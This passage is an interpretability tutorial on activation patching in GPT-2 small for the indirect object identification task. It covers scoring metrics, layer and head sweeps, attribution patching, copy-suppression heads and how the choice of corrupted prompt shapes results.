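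Log probability detects general damage well but can mislead when a patch suppresses only the wrong name. In the fourth row, log P(Mary) rises by 0.89 although the logit of "Mary" hasn't changed, because the probability taken from "John" goes to other tokens. In Nanda's example about cities, "Rome" has a logit of 100 and everything else has 0, so removing the preference for "Rome" greatly increases the log probability of "Paris", along with that of every other token. Nanda suggests that the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin" might be the most principled measure there, since "Berlin" is the answer to neither prompt. The IOI counterpart would be the logit of "Mary" minus that of a name from outside the sentence. In the table, that difference would rise only when the patch raises the logit of "Mary".

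### Averaging before or after the division

With more than one prompt, the student can average the logit differences and then divide, or calculate a score for each prompt and average those. The notebook averages the logit differences first. The choice makes little difference on its prompts because the four pairs have similar denominators: 6.54, 6.51, 7.00 and 8.37. A patch that adds 1 to every prompt's logit difference scores 0.141 by the first method and 0.142 by the second.

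The methods come apart when one denominator is tiny. This happens if the model can't do the task on some prompt, or if the corruption barely changes its answer. Here is a made-up set of three pairs:

| Pair | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Patched − corrupted | Clean − corrupted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | −3.5 | −2.8 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 4.0 | −4.0 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
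| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The patch recovered a tenth of the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences on the two prompts where there was something to restore. But the average of the three scores is 1.73, which suggests that the patch did more than restore the clean answer. Averaging before dividing gives 2.0 / 15.1 = 0.13. If the patch had instead lowered pair C's logit difference by 0.5, the average of the scores would have been −1.6, and the ratio of the averages would have been 0.07.

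Averaging before dividing weights each pair's score by its denominator. Pair C gets less than 1% of the weight, so it does little harm. The weighting also gives more influence to prompts with a large gap between clean and corrupted. In the notebook, the Martin and Amy pair accounts for 29% of the result rather than 25%, which hardly matters, but in a larger dataset a few prompts could dominate the result.

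Someone who needs per-prompt scores, for example to see whether a head matters in only some templates, can exclude prompts whose denominator falls below a minimum. They should choose that minimum before running any patches and report how many prompts it excluded. If they save the three raw logit differences for each prompt, they can calculate the result both ways later without rerunning the model.

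## First sweep: the residual stream and whole layers at each position

The exercise starts with coarse patches and moves on to finer ones. The student denoises, copying clean activations into runs on the S2-swapped prompts. The first sweep covers the residual stream at the start of each layer, and two more cover the output of each attention layer and of each MLP. All three activations have the same shape, so one loop handles them all:

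```
clean_cache = run_and_cache(clean_prompts)

for activation in [resid_pre, attn_out, mlp_out]:
    for layer in 0..11:
        for position in 0..14:
            logits = run(corrupted_prompts, but overwrite
                         activation[layer, position]
                         with its value in clean_cache)
            score[activation, layer, position] =
                recovery_score(logit_diff(logits))
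```

Each of the three sweeps takes 180 patched runs, for a total of 540, and every run processes the eight prompts together. The activation names come from TransformerLens' notebook. "resid_pre" is the residual stream before a layer adds its output, so row 7 of the "resid_pre" map includes the outputs of layers 0 to 6 but not layer 7. In TransformerLens' patching module, "get_act_patch_attn_out" runs the whole attention sweep and returns a grid of layers by positions.

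The student plots each grid as a heat map with layers as rows and positions as columns. The notebook labels the columns with the tokens of the first prompt, but each score is computed from the average over all eight prompts. The column for the second " John" therefore represents S2 in every prompt.

### Cells with a known answer

More than two-thirds of the cells in each map have a score that the student can work out in advance.

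The prompts are identical through position 9, so positions 0 to 9 must score 0 in every layer of all three maps. These positions make up 120 of the 180 cells in each map and include the columns for S1 and IO. The name movers copy "Mary" from IO, but the corrupted run already has the clean value there, so patching restores nothing. The zeros therefore don't show that the model doesn't use the first two names.

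In the layer 0 row of the residual stream map, S2 must score exactly 1, and positions 11 to 14 must score 0 because no attention head has yet carried the difference beyond S2. That leaves 55 cells to measure, in layers 1 to 11 at positions 10 to 14.

The attention and MLP maps have four more fixed zeros, at layer 11 and positions 10 to 13. No later attention layer can carry information from those positions to END, so patching layer 11's output there can't change the prediction.

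With 12 more runs, the student can copy in the clean residual stream at positions 10 to 14 together, at each layer in turn. The score must be 1 at every layer, because the rest of the model then computes only from clean values. This tests the hook in rows where no single cell has a known score of 1.

Common bugs leave recognisable patterns. If the student forgets to remove a hook, it stays active in later runs. Once the loop has patched S2 at layer 0, every later run then reproduces the clean run, and every remaining cell scores 1. TransformerLens' "run_with_hooks" avoids this by attaching the hook for one run only. If the exact 1 seems to be in the wrong column, the student may have counted positions without the start-of-text marker, which puts S2 at 9 instead of 10.

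### Recovery moves from S2 to END

Before running the sweep, Nanda predicted that patching END would matter a lot in later layers and not at all in early ones, and the map matches this prediction. In the early layers nearly all the recovery is at S2. Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to END, where a single patch restores almost the full clean score. The columns for the tokens between them, "gave", "the" and "bag", stay close to 0.

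A high score at S2 in layer 5, for example, means that earlier heads have not yet moved the information about which name is repeated to other positions in a form that affects the output. If they had already moved it to END, the corrupted version would be there too, and patching S2 would be too late to correct it. At the start of layer 9, S2 still holds the corrupted name, but later layers no longer depend much on it, so patching S2 there has little effect.

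The timing fits the circuit, since the four S-inhibition heads, which read from S2 and write to END, are in layers 7 and 8. At the start of layer 8, patching S2 can affect only the layer 8 heads among these four, and patching END restores only what the layer 7 heads wrote, so neither patch alone should recover the full logit difference.

### Cumulative and incremental patches

The residual stream at a position is a running total. At the start of layer L it equals

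x_L = x_0 + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_(L−1) + m_(L−1))

where x_0 is the starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts at that position. A residual stream patch replaces the whole sum. As the tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) puts it, it "captures everything accumulated up to that point". A patch on an attention or MLP layer replaces one term and leaves the rest of the sum corrupted.

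To see how different the two maps can look, suppose a model's attention layer 7 copies the name at S2 to END, the model's answer depends only on that copy, and no other layer does anything relevant.

| Patch | Score at S2 | Score at END |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, start of layers 0 to 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual stream, start of layers 8 to 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention output, layer 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention output, any other layer | 0 | 0 |
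| MLP output, any layer | 0 | 0 |

The residual stream map has twelve bright cells, eight at S2 and four at END, while the attention map has one. The model performed only one step of computation, moving the name in layer 7. The residual stream map has more bright cells because a vector stays in the residual stream until something overwrites or cancels it, so counting them would overstate the number of steps.

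Subtracting neighbouring rows of the residual stream map does not give the layer scores. A patch at END at the start of layer 9 corrects the input to that layer, so its name movers recompute their outputs and attend to the right name. The score is therefore already high for a patch made before layer 9 runs, and it barely changes in the next row, even though patching the output of attention layer 9 alone also raises it.

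The notebook also uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. Nanda found that the clean run can't do the task at all until layer 7, and that almost all of its performance comes from attention layer 9. Yet patching gives END a high score by the start of layer 9. At that point the stream at END already contains what the model needs to find the answer, mainly which name to avoid, but little of the answer itself. The logit lens shows the improvement later than patching does because it only detects information that already points towards one of the two names in the output.

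### The attention map

The attention sweep separates the contributions of individual attention layers, which the residual stream adds together. Nanda reports that several attention layers matter, the early ones at S2 and the later ones at END, and that almost nothing matters at other positions.

The outputs of the early attention layers at S2 have scores that are not close to 0, so those layers add something there that the rest of the model uses. The residual stream map alone can't show this. It would look much the same if the early heads did nothing useful and layers 7 and 8 simply carried the name "John" from S2 to END, where later heads copied any name that didn't match it. Recovery would still move from S2 to END around layers 7 and 8, but the early attention layers' outputs at S2 would score about 0. The actual scores fit a circuit whose duplicate-token and induction heads, in layers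 0, 3, 5 and 6, detect the repetition at S2. The layer scores alone can't show what the heads add.

At END, layers 7 and 8 have a clear positive effect, as expected from the S-inhibition heads in those layers. Layer 9 also has a positive effect, but layers 10 and 11 do not. Nanda found the same signs when measuring only what each layer adds directly to the logit difference, and took this as a hint that the last few layers matter mainly through this direct contribution.

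The signs also match the heads in the circuit. Layer 9 contains two of the three name movers. Layer 10 contains the third, but also the negative name mover 10.7, and layer 11 contains the other negative name mover, 11.10. An attention layer's output is the sum of its twelve heads (plus a constant), so a helpful head and a harmful one can largely cancel each other out. A layer that scores close to 0 may still contain heads with large effects, which is the main reason to patch heads one at a time.

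### The MLP map and its exception

The MLP map is mostly blank. Nanda finds this unsurprising, because IOI is more about moving information between positions than about processing it.

The model needs its MLPs for IOI even if the map is blank. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first, the model failed at the task, with a logit difference of −1.1. The sweep misses this partly because it patches one MLP at one position at a time, so it can't detect work that several MLPs share. It also compares two sentences that need almost the same processing. If an MLP helps the model recognise that a name should come next, its output will be much the same in both runs, and copying it across changes little.

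The exception is MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer, which scores high at S2. After the patch, the residual stream at S2 in the shops prompt still contains the embedding of " Mary" (the starting vector for that token), but also the output that MLP 0 produced when the token was " John". The high score means that later layers depend largely on MLP 0's output rather than the embedding.

Nanda doesn't think MLP 0's high score at S2 has much to do with IOI. Researchers often find that removing MLP 0 ruins GPT-2 small's performance whatever the task. Nanda's best guess is that MLP 0 acts as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers mostly get a token's identity from MLP 0's output instead of the original embedding. In that case, MLP 0 matters at S2 because that is the only position where the two prompts have different tokens. Its high score would then be close to a repeat of the residual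 stream's score of exactly 1 at layer 0, and MLP 0 wouldn't count as a step in working out who received the bag.

When Nanda wrote the notebook, he had only suggestive evidence for this and asked for someone to investigate it properly. In the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues found that knocking out MLP 0 alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, but this doesn't settle the question because it would happen whether MLP 0 identifies tokens in general or does something specific to IOI.

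### Later evidence on MLP 0

The most direct support comes from *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of the negative name mover 10.7. The researchers subtracted the token embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after MLP 0 had added its output. The model's average loss over 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The loss should have risen a lot if later layers relied on the original embedding, so they seem not to need it on ordinary text.

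The same study also found a limit to the idea. It defines a token's "effective embedding" as MLP 0's output when attention is switched off, so that it depends on the token alone. The researchers took cases where head 10.7 was especially useful and, for the tokens it attended to most, kept only the part of the head's input that lay along their effective embeddings. Its attention to those tokens averaged 0.21 before the change and fell by a median of 0.09. When they instead used the residual stream just before the head, from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and the start marker, the median drop was 0.06. Some of the information that later heads use about a token therefore comes from layers after MLP 0, even without context from other words.

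Nanda also guessed that the first attention layer does little. This affects how to interpret the score at S2, because MLP 0 runs after attention layer 0 and could be passing on that layer's output. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the inputs to MLP 0 on the task of completing a range of years. They found that it didn't rely on any attention head before it, and concluded that it depends mainly on the token embeddings. This supports Nanda's guess for GPT-2 small, although on a different task.

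But the first attention layer can matter even if MLP 0 gets most of its information from the token itself. Two of the three duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, 0.1 and 0.10, are in layer 0. *First Attentions Last* (2025) found that in two larger GPT-2 models, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, removing the first attention layer damaged text prediction far more than removing any later one. "Doesn't do much" is therefore too strong as a general description of the layer.

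Nanda's explanation for why MLP 0 has this role is more speculative. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end, a practice called weight tying. These are different jobs, so a shared matrix is a compromise, and Nanda suggested that the model might use some of its early parameters to make up for it. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) showed that the tied matrix is shaped more for output than for input. They compared two versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, one tied and one with separate matrices. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix but only 0.53 with the separate input matrix (1 would mean that the vectors point the same way).

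When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied model from scratch, about 70% of the training signal to the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. Multiplying the signal from the input side by five made the matrix slightly more like an input matrix, which suggests the imbalance is a cause of the bias. A matrix shaped mostly for output could lead the first layers to rework the embeddings. But they didn't study GPT-2 or single out MLP 0, and they had only one training run for each setting. A more direct test of Nanda's explanation would be to run the MLP sweep on tied and untied versions of the same model and see whether MLP 0 scores lower at S2 when the matrices are separate.

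## Second sweep: single heads, their parts and their positions

The second sweep patches one head at a time, which separates heads whose effects cancel out within a layer. The rest of the set-up stays the same.

For each head, the student patches the activation named "z" in TransformerLens, which is the average of the head's value vectors weighted by its attention pattern. It has 64 numbers at each position. The head multiplies z by a fixed output matrix, so patching z has the same effect as patching the head's output. Patching all 15 positions together takes 144 runs, one per head, while patching each position separately takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs.

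The shorter sweep shows which heads matter, and the longer one also shows where they write. Many of the extra runs are unnecessary, because any cell that must be zero in the attention map must also be zero for each head. That leaves 672 cells to measure. A student can skip more runs by doing the 144 patches of the shorter sweep first, then splitting by position only the heads that stand out. This can miss a head whose effects at two positions cancel out.

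### Ten heads in three groups

Ten of the 144 heads stand out in TransformerLens' notebook.

| Group | Heads | Output matters at | Attend mainly to | Part that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | S1 (3.0) or the token after it (5.5, 6.9) | Attention pattern |
| Middle | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Values |
| Late | 9.9 (positive score), 10.7 and 11.10 (negative scores) | END | IO | Attention pattern |

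All ten heads belong to the IOI circuit. The early group contains a duplicate-token head (3.0) and two induction heads. The middle group contains all the S-inhibition heads, and the late group contains one name mover and both negative name movers. The notebook lists "L5H0" as an induction head at one point, but this is a mistake for L5H5. The code below it plots heads 65 and 81, numbered from zero across the whole model, which are 5.5 and 6.9.

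The notebook tests the induction heads on text with no names or grammar. It generates 100 random tokens, repeats the sequence, and measures how strongly each head attends from the second copy of a token to the token that followed the first copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 score highly, so their behavior on IOI sentences looks like a general response to repetition. The test doesn't measure what a head does with the information it attends to.

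Sixteen of the circuit's 26 heads are missing from the list, for different reasons. The previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, act just after S1, where both runs have the same activations, so these prompts can't reveal their effect. The backup name movers mostly matter when other heads are disabled. Some of the rest, such as the name mover 9.6, fall outside the top ten.

### Patching values and attention patterns separately

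A head's attention pattern determines which positions it moves information from and to. Its values determine what it moves. At a destination position d,

z(d) = Σ A(d, s) × v(s)

where the sum runs over the source positions s up to d, A is the attention weight and v is the value vector. The student can patch in the clean values and leave the corrupted pattern in place, or do the opposite.

Patching the values alone restores part of the answer for the middle heads but does almost nothing for the early and late ones. Patching the pattern alone gives the opposite result. The groups separate clearly on a scatter plot of value scores against output scores, while the heat map of value scores is hard to read.

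The difference between the two runs explains these results. The middle heads attend from END to S2 in both, because both prompts repeat a name there. But the content at S2 marks "John" as the repeat in the clean run and "Mary" in the corrupted run. The clean values therefore supply the missing information, while the clean pattern is nearly the same as the corrupted one.

The late heads attend from END to one of the first two names, "Mary" in the clean run and "John" in the corrupted run. The prompts are identical before position 10, so the value vectors at those names are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. The change in the heads' output therefore comes entirely from their attention patterns.

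The early heads work in the same way at S2. Head 3.0 attends from the second "John" to the first in the clean run, and from the second "Mary" to the first in the corrupted run. The values at both earlier names are the same in the two runs, but the head collects a different one. Wang and colleagues found that the early heads mainly pass on the position of the first mention. Patching in outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered it by less than 8% as much.

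The notebook also reports that a head's value score and pattern score roughly add up to its output score. Writing A and v for the clean run and A′ and v′ for the corrupted run, the change in z splits into three terms:

Av − A′v′ = A′(v − v′) + (A − A′)v′ + (A − A′)(v − v′)

The value patch produces A′(v − v′), and the pattern patch produces (A − A′)v′. Neither produces the last term, (A − A′)(v − v′), which is nonzero only if some source position has both a different attention weight and a different value. This term is small in this circuit because the middle heads read changed values with nearly unchanged weights, while the early and late heads put changed weights on unchanged values. Later layers respond only roughly in proportion to the change in z, so the scores add up only approximately.

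The heads below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. "Effect per unit of attention" is how much the head would change the logit difference if it put all its attention on that position, with the other heads held fixed.

| Head | Attention weights, clean / corrupted | Effect per unit of attention, clean / corrupted | Output patch | Value patch | Pattern patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | S2: 0.5 / 0.5 | S2: +2 / −2 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
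| Late, positive | IO: 0.6 / 0.1; S1: 0.1 / 0.6 | IO: +4 / +4; S1: −4 / −4 | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Late, negative | IO: 0.6 / 0.1; S1: 0.1 / 0.6 | IO: −2 / −2; S1: +2 / +2 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Mixed | S2: 0.6 / 0.2 | S2: +1 / −1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The mixed head shows how the rule can fail. The effects of its value and pattern patches cancel, yet patching its whole output adds 0.8 to the logit difference. A student who skipped the output sweep and added up the two effects would conclude that this head has no effect.

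Head 9.9's values matter even though patching them gives a score of 0. The head can raise the logit of "Mary" only because its value vector at IO carries that name. The score is 0 because the corrupted run already has the same vector there.

The pattern comes from queries and keys, which the student can also patch separately. For the early and late heads, the keys at the first two names are the same in both runs, so the query should account for nearly all of the pattern score. The early heads' query is at S2, where the token differs between the runs, and the late heads' query is at END, where the S-inhibition heads have added information about which name to avoid.

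TransformerLens has one function that patches outputs, queries, keys, values and patterns for every head, and another that does the same position by position. In the position-by-position maps, each column is the position the head writes to for outputs, queries and patterns, and the position it reads from for keys and values. A middle head should therefore show a large effect at END in the output map and at S2 in the value map, which shows both ends of the transfer. The maps don't show which earlier head supplied the information at S2. Researchers test such connections with path patching, which changes one head's output only along chosen routes to another component.

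### When a gradient approximation is worth its error

Patching all five activations at every position takes 5 × 2,160 = 10,800 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of those scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient for every activation in the corrupted run, which gives the slope of the logit difference as that activation changes. The estimated effect of a patch is

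(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors element by element and adding up the results. Dividing by the usual denominator gives an estimated recovery score. A student who starts from the notebook has to turn gradients back on, because it disables them at the top to save memory.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes instead of 10,800. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The exact sweep is still practical for IOI because GPT-2 small is a small model and the prompts are short. The approximation becomes useful for larger models, longer prompts or finer parts, such as single neurons.

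In Nanda's tests on IOI, the estimates were close to the exact scores for head outputs, queries, keys, values and patterns, including when each position had its own patch. They were poor for the residual stream and MLP 0. A straight-line estimate works best for small changes, and patching either one replaces much of the input to later layers. Nanda also suspected that LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, contributed to the errors, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing it from GPT-2 small didn't significantly improve the residual stream estimates.

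Good agreement overall can still hide a serious error for one head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and exact effects for GPT-2 small on IOI, using the log probability of the right name as the metric. For the five most important heads, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects. The top 20 heads by estimate included 19 of the true top 20, but the top ten included only eight of the true top ten. Head 4.11 had a true effect of 0.765 and an estimate of 0.174, which moved it from 7th place to 27th. (Anyone comparing head labels should know that an appendix to the paper calls 10.7 a name mover and 9.9 a negative one, which is the wrong way round.)

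Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes, reduced the error from 18% to 12%. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced it to 3% but required ten times as many backward passes.

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to shortlist heads, then checking them with exact patches. The exact patches will correct any overestimates, but the student never checks a head that the estimate wrongly leaves out. The shortlist should therefore be much longer than the expected number of important heads, and a few exact patches outside it can also help. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that the same components tended to be wrong on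 different prompts. Measuring every head exactly on a few prompts would show which estimates to distrust on the rest.

### What direct logit attribution misses

Direct logit attribution takes even less compute, since it needs only the clean run. It splits the logit difference into one term per component, which gave the earlier figure of nearly −2 for head 10.7. In TransformerLens' notebook, heads 9.6 and 9.9 have the largest positive terms, and 10.7 and 11.10 have the largest negative ones. Head 9.9 alone contributes 2.99, compared with a full logit difference of 3.55.

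The method misses the early and middle groups. The early heads act at S2, but the answer's logits are computed only at END. The middle heads write at END, but their output matters because it changes the name movers' queries, and it needn't directly raise either name's logit. Patching reveals both groups because the model recomputes every later layer after the patch.

The two methods can also disagree about a late head. The corrupted set contains the same eight prompts with the answers reversed, so head 9.9 contributes an average of −2.99 there. Patching its output should directly add 5.98 to the logit difference, for a score of 5.98 / 7.10 = 0.84. But the notebook's scatter plots cover only scores from −0.5 to 0.5, which suggests the measured score is much lower. A likely reason is that heads in layers 10 and 11 respond to the patch and undo part of its effect. The negative name movers are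 the obvious candidates.

### Why two heads lower the right answer

Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer on IOI, which looks strange if you consider only that task. *Copy Suppression* explains this as a general behavior that happens to be unhelpful on IOI sentences. When an earlier part of the model predicts a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", an early tendency to copy would predict "love" again, and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely. On IOI sentences, the copied word is the right answer, so the same mechanism lowers the score.

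This explains the negative scores in the sweep. Head 10.7 suppresses whichever name the name movers predicted, so its clean output lowers the logit of "Mary" and its corrupted output lowers that of "John". Patching only its attention pattern causes the same switch, because the head suppresses whichever name it attends to.

The strongest evidence for this account on IOI comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with activations from ABC prompts. The negative heads then attended almost equally to IO and S1, with a gap of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. Their preference for "Mary" therefore depends on the name movers having predicted it. In the notebook, setting 9.9's output at END to zero had a matching effect, making 10.7's contribution to the logit difference less negative by about 1.

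The weights of 10.7 suggest that it does this for most words, not just names. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In a similar test of its queries and keys, the head attended most strongly to the token being predicted 96% of the time. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used another method based on the weights and classed all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

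*Copy Suppression* tested how much of the head's behavior this explains by removing everything 10.7 does except copy suppression and running the model on ordinary web text. The head kept 76.9% of its effect measured by KL divergence, but only 45% measured by the absolute change in the model's loss, so the explanation is less complete by that second measure. Exactly what the head reads is also unclear. The part of the name movers' output that points towards "Mary" in the vocabulary affected its attention slightly less than the rest of their output did, which suggests that 10.7 responds to more than the predicted name.

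It is less clear why training produces such heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge the model's predictions. In line with this, *Copy Suppression* found that head 10.7's direct effect makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident, but the researchers warn that this could be a side effect. They also suggest that the heads form to correct early, indiscriminate copying. Another possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could make the model repeat the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, because weaker versions of these heads appear in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

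Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through training and found that copying develops before suppression. Early in training, the models tend to rank the repeated name above the correct one. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher in only 32% of prompts. Replacing the outputs of a set of copying heads with their averages raised its logit difference by 0.80. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was barely active at that stage, with less than 1% of its attention on the second mention. In models of three sizes, copying that head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement from the rest of training.

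The order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to copying, though it doesn't show why 10.7 formed in GPT-2 small. The Pythia head also has the opposite effect on the task. It attends to S2 and lowers the repeated name's logit, which raises the logit difference, while 10.7 attends to IO and lowers the correct name's logit. The sign of a suppressing head's patching score therefore depends on which name it attends to.

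## Corrupted prompts that swap or replace names

A patch can reveal a component only if the component's activations differ between the two prompts, because copying an identical output from one run to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with Merkel or Biden but misses those that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because these do the same thing in both runs.

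The choice of corrupted prompt therefore largely determines what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues give the example of an IOI prompt corrupted by replacing one name with a random name. The experiment then tests how the model chooses the indirect object over a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object.

### Two variables and four prompts

The S2-swapped prompt changes only one word, but this changes both which name is repeated, "John" or "Mary", and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. In the clean prompt, "John and Mary ... John", the repeated name is "John", which comes first. Varying these two properties independently gives four prompts. The logit difference is logit(Mary) minus logit(John) in all of them.

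| | Repeated name mentioned first | Repeated name mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
| **"John" repeats** | "John and Mary ... John" (clean). Answer: Mary. Logit difference: positive. | "Mary and John ... John". Answer: Mary. Logit difference: positive. Traces the place only. |
| **"Mary" repeats** | "Mary and John ... Mary". Answer: John. Logit difference: negative. Traces the identity only. | "John and Mary ... Mary" (S2-swapped). Answer: John. Logit difference: negative. Traces both, without separating them. |

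The number of changed words does not reliably indicate how many variables changed. Compared with the clean prompt, the S2-swapped prompt changes both variables by replacing one word, while "Mary and John ... Mary" replaces all three names and changes only one variable.

Changing the order of the names also changes which patches have a known result. With S2-swapped prompts, every cell up to position 9 must score 0. The two prompts that begin "Mary and John" differ from the clean prompt from position 2 onwards, so only positions 0 and 1 must score 0 in every layer.

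The student can still predict the layer 0 row of the residual stream map, because patching the stream before any layer has run has the same effect as replacing words. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John ... Mary". Patching S2 turns it into "Mary and John ... John", whose answer is "Mary", so the score should be close to 1. Patching the first two names together turns it into "John and Mary ... Mary", whose answer is "John", so the score should be close to 0.

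Reordering the names also reveals the previous-token heads, which the S2 swap does not. If the sentence begins "Mary and John", the word before "and" is "Mary" instead of "John", and these heads' outputs change. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses this reordering in a test on GPT-2 small. The test patches part of the residual stream after layer 4, at the words that follow the two names, with activations from a prompt that has the first two names in the other order. If the circuit is right, the induction heads should then pass on the position of the indirect object instead of the position of S1, and the name movers should avoid the indirect object.

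### When the corrupted prompt has the same answer

"Mary and John ... John" isolates the position of the repeated name, but the usual recovery score doesn't work with it. The model gives "Mary" the higher logit in both runs, so the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal and the score's denominator is close to 0. If the prompt set contains every sentence in both name orders, the clean and corrupted sets contain the same sentences and answers, and the denominator is exactly 0. For a single sentence, any nonzero denominator reflects the effect of name order on the logit difference, which isn't what the student wants to recover.

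A patch between these two prompts can still have a large effect. Copying the clean S-inhibition outputs into the run on "Mary and John ... John" carries over the information that the repeated name came first. In this sentence the first name is "Mary", the correct answer, so the patch steers the name movers away from it. This can make the model choose "John", which it would not do on either prompt alone. With a clean logit difference of 3.55, a corrupted one of 3.50 and a patched one of −0.99, the recovery score would be −4.49 / 0.05, or about −90.

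The simplest alternative is to report the raw change in logit difference, here −4.49. Another is to measure where the name movers attend. At END, the student takes a name mover's attention to position 4 and subtracts its attention to position 2. This gap should be positive in the clean run, where "Mary" is at position 4, and negative in the corrupted run, where "Mary" is at position 2. The two baselines are far apart again, so the student can calculate

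attention score = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

For example, if the gap is 0.5 in the clean run, −0.5 in the corrupted run and 0.2 in the patched run, the attention score is 0.7. The patch has moved most of the attention to the position that the name mover attends to in the clean run, even though that position now holds the wrong name. A high attention score can therefore occur alongside a large fall in the logit difference. The attention score also covers only effects that pass through the attention of the chosen name movers.

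### An inconsistent row in a published table

Heimersheim and Nanda provide a table of corrupted prompts for IOI and the property each one traces. One row describes moving the names "without changing which one is subject and indirect object" and gives the example "Mary and John ... Mary". The clean sentence is "John and Mary ... John", so the example changes the subject from John to Mary and the indirect object from Mary to John. Read in the ordinary way, the description fits "Mary and John ... John" instead.

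The last column of the row settles which prompt they meant. It lists the property traced as the value of the indirect object but not its position. In the example, the indirect object is still the second name, and only its identity has changed. The example and the traced property therefore agree, and the description is the part to correct. (It is possible to rescue the description by taking "which one" to mean the first or second name, but few readers would.)

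The row above has a smaller error. It describes the S2 swap as changing which name is the "direct and indirect object", but the direct object is the bottle of milk in both sentences. The phrase should be "subject and indirect object".

Because of this mismatch, a student who follows the description will build a prompt with the same answer as the clean one and divide by a number close to 0. The table has no row for a prompt that changes only the names' positions, so that prompt has to come from the two-by-two table.

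### Identity and position signals in the S-inhibition heads

S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a name ("John") or from a position (that of the first name). The S2-swapped prompt can't separate these two signals because it changes both. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) from several kinds of corrupted prompt into runs on the original sentences.

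The researchers built the prompts from three operations. Swapping the first two names changes only the place, while replacing S2 with the indirect object's name changes both the place and the identity. The third operation replaces both names with random ones but keeps the repetition, as in "Alice and Bob ... Alice", which preserves the place but makes the identity signal irrelevant to John and Mary. Combining the operations gave six datasets, including the original. After each patch, they recomputed the later layers and measured the logit difference between the original two names.

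| Identity signal from the S-inhibition heads | Original place | Opposite place |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The place has a larger effect than the identity. When only the identity is wrong, the correct name's logit is still 1.77 higher than the wrong name's, but when only the place is wrong, it is 0.99 lower. When both are wrong, the wrong name leads by almost as much as the correct name did originally, and the name movers attend to S1 instead of the indirect object.

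The two effects nearly add up. Reversing the place lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the row. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × identity

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the opposite one, and identity is 0 for a random name. They report a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values lie above the formula, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average error to about 0.10, or 3%. The constant may reflect a small preference for the right name that doesn't pass through these four heads.

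The same numbers show how much the corrupted prompt can change the apparent importance of a group of heads. The noising scores below assume a baseline of −3.55 when "Mary" is the repeated name and 3.55 when "John" is.

| Corrupted prompt | Logit difference after the patch | Fall | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2-swapped: both variables change | −3.16 | 6.71 | 0.95 |
| "Mary and John ... John": place changes | −0.99 | 4.54 | Undefined |
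| "Mary and John ... Mary": identity changes | 1.77 | 1.78 | 0.25 |

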